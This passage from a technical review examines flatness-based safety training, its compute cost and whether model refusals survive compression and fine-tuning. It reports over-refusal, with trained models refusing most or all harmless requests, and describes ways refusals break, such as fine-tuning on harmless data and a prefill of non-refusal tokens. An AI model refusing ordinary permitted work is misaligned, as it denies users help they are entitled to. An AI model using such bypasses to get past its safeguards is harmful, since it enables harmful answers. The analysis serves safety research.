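
Yang and colleagues treat everything perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. That includes nearly the whole weight space and almost all of any random direction, yet Peng and colleagues found wide basins in random directions. The danger must therefore come from particular directions within the perpendicular space. For compression, it would be useful to measure how much of the rounding error lies along those directions.

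Some evidence supports average-case flatness as a predictor. Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-weight language model in several ways, including with SAM and with random noise added to the weights. The models that lost the least performance under noise also lost the least during later fine-tuning, and training with noise did better than SAM. The experiment measured general performance after fine-tuning and did not test whether refusal survives compression.

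### The curvature of refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured flatness without moving the weights. They used the Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of each refusal:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,g_i^\top,\qquad g_i=\nabla\log p_w(r_i\mid x_i)$$

The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is the greatest average squared slope along any direction. If two refusals have slopes of 3 and −3 along some direction, their average slope is zero, but their average squared slope, which the Fisher matrix uses, is 9. Guo and colleagues calculated it separately for each block of weights.

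Before safety training, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The steepest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the total measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers.

As with the other losses, greater confidence could explain much of that fall. When a model chooses between a refusal and a harmful answer, the squared derivative of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the logit difference between the two is 0.25 at a refusal probability of 0.5 and 0.0025 at 0.95. This hundredfold reduction occurs even if the logit difference remains equally sensitive to the weights.

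The flatter models had an ASR near zero after safety training, but fine-tuning them on 100 harmless examples raised it to as much as 85.7%. In one block of the final layer, the largest eigenvalue grew by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, in which the model goes from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. The rise in curvature could also be a result of weakened refusals, since the slope of the loss grows as refusals become less likely.

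Adaptive SAM reduced the early loss of refusals, but it helped less as the fine-tuning data grew. These results may not apply to compression, but they show that a model can have low curvature at its released weights and still have fragile refusals.

### Objections to flatness measures

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. The standard reply is to use relative measures of sharpness, such as those behind VISAGE and adaptive SAM.

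A relative measure can fail to reflect changes that matter for compression. If a developer multiplies a whole layer by 10 and divides the next by 10, the rounding steps scale with the weights and the rounded model behaves as before, so a good predictor should stay the same. But AWQ reduces rounding damage by rescaling some weights relative to others in the same group. This changes the rounded model but not the original model's outputs, so a measure that is unaffected by every rescaling that preserves those outputs would have the same value before and after the rescaling.

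Shortcuts for calculating flatness can introduce further errors. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined one that multiplies the squared length of the output layer's weights by other terms. Adding the same amount to every token's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the measure can grow without limit. For example, with two tokens and one input, the weights (1, −1) have a squared length of 2. Adding 10 to both gives (11, 9), which makes identical predictions but has a squared length of 202. Opazo proposes subtracting the average from the weights first, which turns both versions into (1, −1).

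Opazo also shows that low curvature can hide steep slopes on individual examples. At the minimum of an average loss, the slopes of different examples cancel out, but the individual slopes need not be zero. In a small classifier, a published formula based on curvature alone predicted a loss increase of 0.000011 for one example, but the actual increase was 0.0023, more than 210 times as large. A refusal loss could likewise be flat on average while a small change in the weights makes some refusals much less likely and others more likely. Opazo's experiments used image classifiers and small algorithmic tasks, so they don't show how often this happens with refusals.

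The most important objection for SAM is that the refusal loss scores a fixed refusal, while users see whatever the model generates. Chen and colleagues found basins with abrupt edges when they scored generated answers, but a smooth curve when they scored the probabilities of fixed answers. Suppose a model chooses between a refusal and a harmful answer, and always picks the more likely one. If the refusal's lead in logits falls from 5 to 1, the refusal loss rises from 0.007 to 0.31, but the model still refuses every time. If the lead falls by another 2, the harmful answer is ahead by 1 and the model never refuses.

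The loss can also be low even when the model often gets the first word of a refusal wrong, because training code commonly averages the loss over tokens. In a 20-token refusal where each token has a probability of 0.99, the average loss is 0.01. If the first token's probability falls to 0.3, the average rises only to 0.07, but the model starts its answer some other way 70% of the time. The opening can change the rest of the answer. Bach and colleagues' repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3% of requests, but to 63% when they started its answer with four tokens that weren't a refusal.

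Scoring generated answers, as VISAGE does, avoids this problem. But a count of refusals has no useful gradient, so SAM has to flatten a substitute such as the refusal loss. A developer could give the first few tokens more weight in that loss, but would still need to count refusals in the compressed model.

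## What flat-safety training costs in compute and helpfulness

SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. In published results, flat-safety training and related methods take from 2% longer than ordinary training to nearly six times as long, but this adds a few hours at most because safety training is short. The effect on helpfulness is less certain. Benchmark scores barely change, but a model can also have a very flat refusal loss because it refuses every request, and there appears to be no published over-refusal test of any model trained this way.

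### Time and memory for each step

An ordinary training step runs the model forward on a batch to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the whole step takes about as long as three forward passes. SAM computes a second gradient, which brings the total to about six. SAM also has to store the uphill move so that it can restore the weights afterwards. At 32 bits per weight, that takes 11 gigabytes for a model with 2.8 billion weights and 32 gigabytes for one with 8 billion.

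Memory can be the harder limit. When Luo and colleagues tried full SAM on Pythia-2.8B, with a complete copy of the model on each of two A100 GPUs, training ran out of memory even with one example per batch.

A developer can save time by using SAM only on every fifth step. Four ordinary steps and one double step cost as much as six ordinary ones, or 1.2 times ordinary training. ShaPO, which flattens the preference loss for selected weights, follows this schedule, but Yang and colleagues report longer times for its token-level version:

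| Model | DPO | ShaPO-T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 16 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 18 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46 minutes | 89 minutes | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 minutes | 85 minutes | 1.9 |

Yang and colleagues' printed algorithm may explain the gap. It computes the first gradient and the uphill move at every step, but on four steps out of five it discards the result and computes an ordinary gradient. That would nearly double the running time, as happened with the two larger models. It doesn't explain the smaller models' ratio of 1.3, unless some other overhead slowed the larger ones more. The smaller models used batches of 128 and the larger ones 32, so the larger models needed four times as many steps to process the same data. Skipping the unused gradients would save time without changing the trained model.

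The reward-level version took even longer, at 99 minutes for LLaMA-3-8B, because a second model has to score the answers. Those scores don't change during training, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them.

Methods that flatten the harmful-answer loss need more gradients. Nguyen and colleagues timed four kinds of safety training for Llama-2-7B on one A100, using LoRA:

| Safety training | Gradients per step | Time | Peak memory |
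|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.00 hours | 53.7 GB |
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.98 hours | 54.7 GB |
| Booster | 3 | 5.09 hours | 64.4 GB |
| Antibody | 4 | 5.81 hours | 64.6 GB |

Huang and colleagues, who designed Booster, put its training time at about three times that of ordinary training, as its number of gradients would suggest. The higher figure in the table would make sense if each gradient on harmful answers took twice as long as one on refusals, perhaps because harmful answers are longer. Antibody's extra gradient, which uses short stock refusals, added only 0.72 hours. The stored perturbation can't account for Booster's extra 10.7 gigabytes of memory, because with LoRA the perturbation covers only the small added matrices.

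Zeroth-order refinement estimates slopes from random weight changes, so it has no backward pass. Liu and colleagues spent 1,147 seconds on 100 steps of ordinary safety training and 152 seconds on ten refinement steps, which increased training time by 13%. Peak memory was 80 gibibytes during safety training and 26 during refinement, because refinement doesn't have to store gradients or the intermediate results of a backward pass. A developer who runs both stages still needs 80 gibibytes, so the saving helps only developers who start with a safety-trained model.

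Each refinement step took 15.2 seconds, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary step, even though two forward passes should take only two thirds as long as a forward and a backward pass. Generating billions of random numbers and changing every weight several times may explain the extra time, or the total may include the time spent scoring layers.

### Cheaper variants and what they give up

Perturbing only some of the weights saves memory but little time. When ShaPO perturbs its small selection of weights in LLaMA-3-8B, storing the perturbation takes 76 megabytes instead of 32 gigabytes. But the selected weights can lie in any layer, so the first gradient still requires a backward pass through most of the model, and the second gradient covers every weight. Perturbing fewer weights also means that training doesn't directly flatten the loss along the others.

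Logits-SAM saves nearly all the extra time by perturbing only the output layer. One step works as follows:

1. Run the model forward once and keep the output layer's inputs.
2. Compute the gradient for the output layer alone and move that layer's weights uphill.
3. Recompute the token scores from the stored inputs.
4. Run one backward pass through the whole model from the new loss, restore the output layer and update all the weights.

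When sharpness-aware minimization is applied only to the output layer, the compute-heavy passes through the other layers happen only once. The output layer holds 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B, and Luo and colleagues measured 2% to 3% extra time with almost no extra memory. This method has the lowest overhead of the sharpness-aware methods tested on refusals, but it may also be the least useful for compression, since 4-bit tools usually don't round that layer.

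A third way to save compute is to reuse earlier calculations. Kim and colleagues, who applied SAM to reinforcement learning on mathematics, point to LookSAM and Momentum-SAM. LookSAM computes a new SAM gradient only periodically and reuses part of it in between. Momentum-SAM takes its uphill direction from the optimizer's running average of past gradients, so it doesn't need a separate first gradient. Both rely on information that becomes less accurate as the weights change. PATCHER's defence against harmful fine-tuning weakened when it reused each simulated attack for longer, but those attacks were much larger perturbations than SAM's, so reusing a SAM gradient for a few steps could do much less harm.

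Using SAM less often also weakens its flattening effect. When Kim and colleagues used it every fifth step instead of every tenth, their models solved more problems given many attempts but fewer on the first attempt. A developer who lengthens the interval to save time therefore can't expect the same model.

### Safety training as part of a full run

If safety training takes a share $s$ of all post-training compute, and flattening multiplies the compute for safety training by $k$, the total rises by a fraction $s(k-1)$. None of these studies reports $s$. If it were 5%, doubling the compute for safety training would add 5% to the total, and Antibody's factor of 5.8 would add 24%. Both percentages would be far smaller if the total included pretraining.

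The extra training time is modest in absolute terms. ShaPO added 43 minutes on two H100s for LLaMA-3-8B, or about 1.4 GPU-hours, while Antibody added 4.8 hours on one A100. A developer does this extra training once, before release, no matter how many people later compress the model.

If the developer mixes safety examples into general training and applies SAM to every batch, $s$ is close to 1, and SAM could double the total training compute for supervised or preference training. The relative increase is smaller in reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes into generating answers. Kim and colleagues measured 90.17 seconds for an ordinary step and 90.56 for a SAM step with a 3-billion-weight model, a difference of 0.4%.

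Finding good settings can take more compute than the method itself. Luo and colleagues tried three radii, and a full run for each triples the compute. Refining every layer takes 152 seconds per setting, so trying all 20 of Liu and colleagues' settings would take 51 minutes, more than two and a half times as long as the preceding safety training. The developer would also have to compress and test every resulting model.

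### Why refusing everything is a flat solution

The refusal loss covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't rise when a model starts refusing harmless ones. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and answering, and the refusal's lead in logits is $b$ for a harmless request and $a+b$ for a harmful one. The weight $b$ is a general tendency to refuse, and $a$ is the model's response to signs of harm. The refusal loss is

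$$L_{\text{refusal}}=\log\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right)$$

This depends only on the sum $a+b$, so training raises $a$ and $b$ equally. If the model starts at $a=0$ and $b=-3$, it refuses 5% of all requests. After training raises both weights by 4, it refuses 99% of harmful requests but also 73% of harmless ones.

Flattening makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Within a radius of 1, the worst weight change lowers $a+b$ by $\sqrt2$. To keep the loss after that change as low as it was at the trained weights, training has to raise $a+b$ by another $\sqrt2$, half of it through $b$. The model then refuses 85% of harmless requests.

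The usual remedy is to add a loss on helpful answers to harmless requests, here $\log(1+e^{b})$. The table compares a model that tells the two kinds of request apart with one that refuses everything:

| Weights | Harmless requests refused | Highest refusal loss within radius 1 | Highest combined loss within radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=10,\ b=-5$ | 0.7% | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| $a=0,\ b=10$ | Over 99.9% | 0.0002 | 11.0 |

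A model that refuses everything scores as both safer and flatter than a helpful model when measured by the refusal loss alone. With a helpfulness term added, the helpful model ranks higher. This term should also apply at the perturbed weights, because otherwise it protects helpful answers in the released model but not necessarily in compressed copies.

Ordinary refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving them "legally and securely". Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%. When 80% of the training weight was on helpful answers to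 other requests, it still refused 71%.

The choice of harmless examples therefore matters as well as their weight. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful training data. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases:

| Training of the Llama 3 model | Refused on OR-Bench-Hard | Refused on mathematics problems | ASR on SORRY-Bench |
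|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and matched requests | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that models often treat as harmful. Training with the matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal and made the model slightly less safe, but the model still refused more than half of the requests in this benchmark. None of this training used SAM. If a developer added SAM to the version with Alpaca, anyone who tested only harmful requests would see its low attack success rate as a success.

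### What researchers have measured

Liu and colleagues report the most direct comparison of general ability before and after flattening. They averaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy over 11 standard tasks, at 16 bits and after rounding the weights to 4 bits:

| Training | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 67.77% | 65.32% | 2.45 |
| Ordinary safety training | 66.53% | 62.72% | 3.81 |
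| Then refinement of selected layers | 66.55% | 62.20% | 4.35 |

Before rounding, ordinary safety training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and refinement didn't lower it further. After rounding, the original model kept more of its accuracy than either safety-trained model. The refined model lost the most, but only by half a point, which could be chance. Flattening a safety loss doesn't necessarily flatten the overall loss, and refinement clearly didn't make general ability more resistant to rounding, even though it lowered the attack success rate according to some judges.

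These accuracy scores probably don't measure over-refusal. Such tests usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so a model that would refuse to write any answer could still score well.

ShaPO's main measure besides attack success rate is a win rate, which Yang and colleagues present as a measure of safety. They conclude from it that flattening doesn't make the model "overly conservative". But a judge asked which answer is safer could prefer a refusal every time, so a model could have a high win rate and still refuse far too often. The paper's appendix adds running times, probe results and more attack success rates, but no test of helpfulness or over-refusal. The risk of over-refusal may be greater for the reward-level version, because its reward model scores only how harmless an answer is, not how useful it is.

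The evidence on helpfulness is better for Logits-SAM, though it comes from models trained on general preferences instead of safety data. With Mistral-7B, adding Logits-SAM to DPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.49 to 5.79. Sharpness-aware training therefore doesn't have to make a model less helpful. Luo and colleagues ran their refusal experiment on another model, Gemma-2B-IT, and report only how often it refused harmful requests, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

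For Booster and Antibody, the evidence is how well the models learned a new task after safety training. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with no harmful examples. Accuracy was 12.2% after ordinary safety training, 16.5% after Booster and 15.8% after Antibody, so flattening the harmful-answer loss didn't stop the model from learning. When the fine-tuning data were general instructions with some harmful examples mixed in, Antibody's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary training, a difference of three or four answers out of 105. Fine-tuning on a harmless task also teaches the model to answer that kind of request, so it could hide over-refusal that was present at release.

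A developer could easily run the missing test by training ordinary and flattened versions of a model that refuse equally many harmful requests, then counting each version's refusals on OR-Bench or XSTest, which contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. Repeating the count after 4-bit rounding and pruning would show whether the compressed model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just tends to refuse both.
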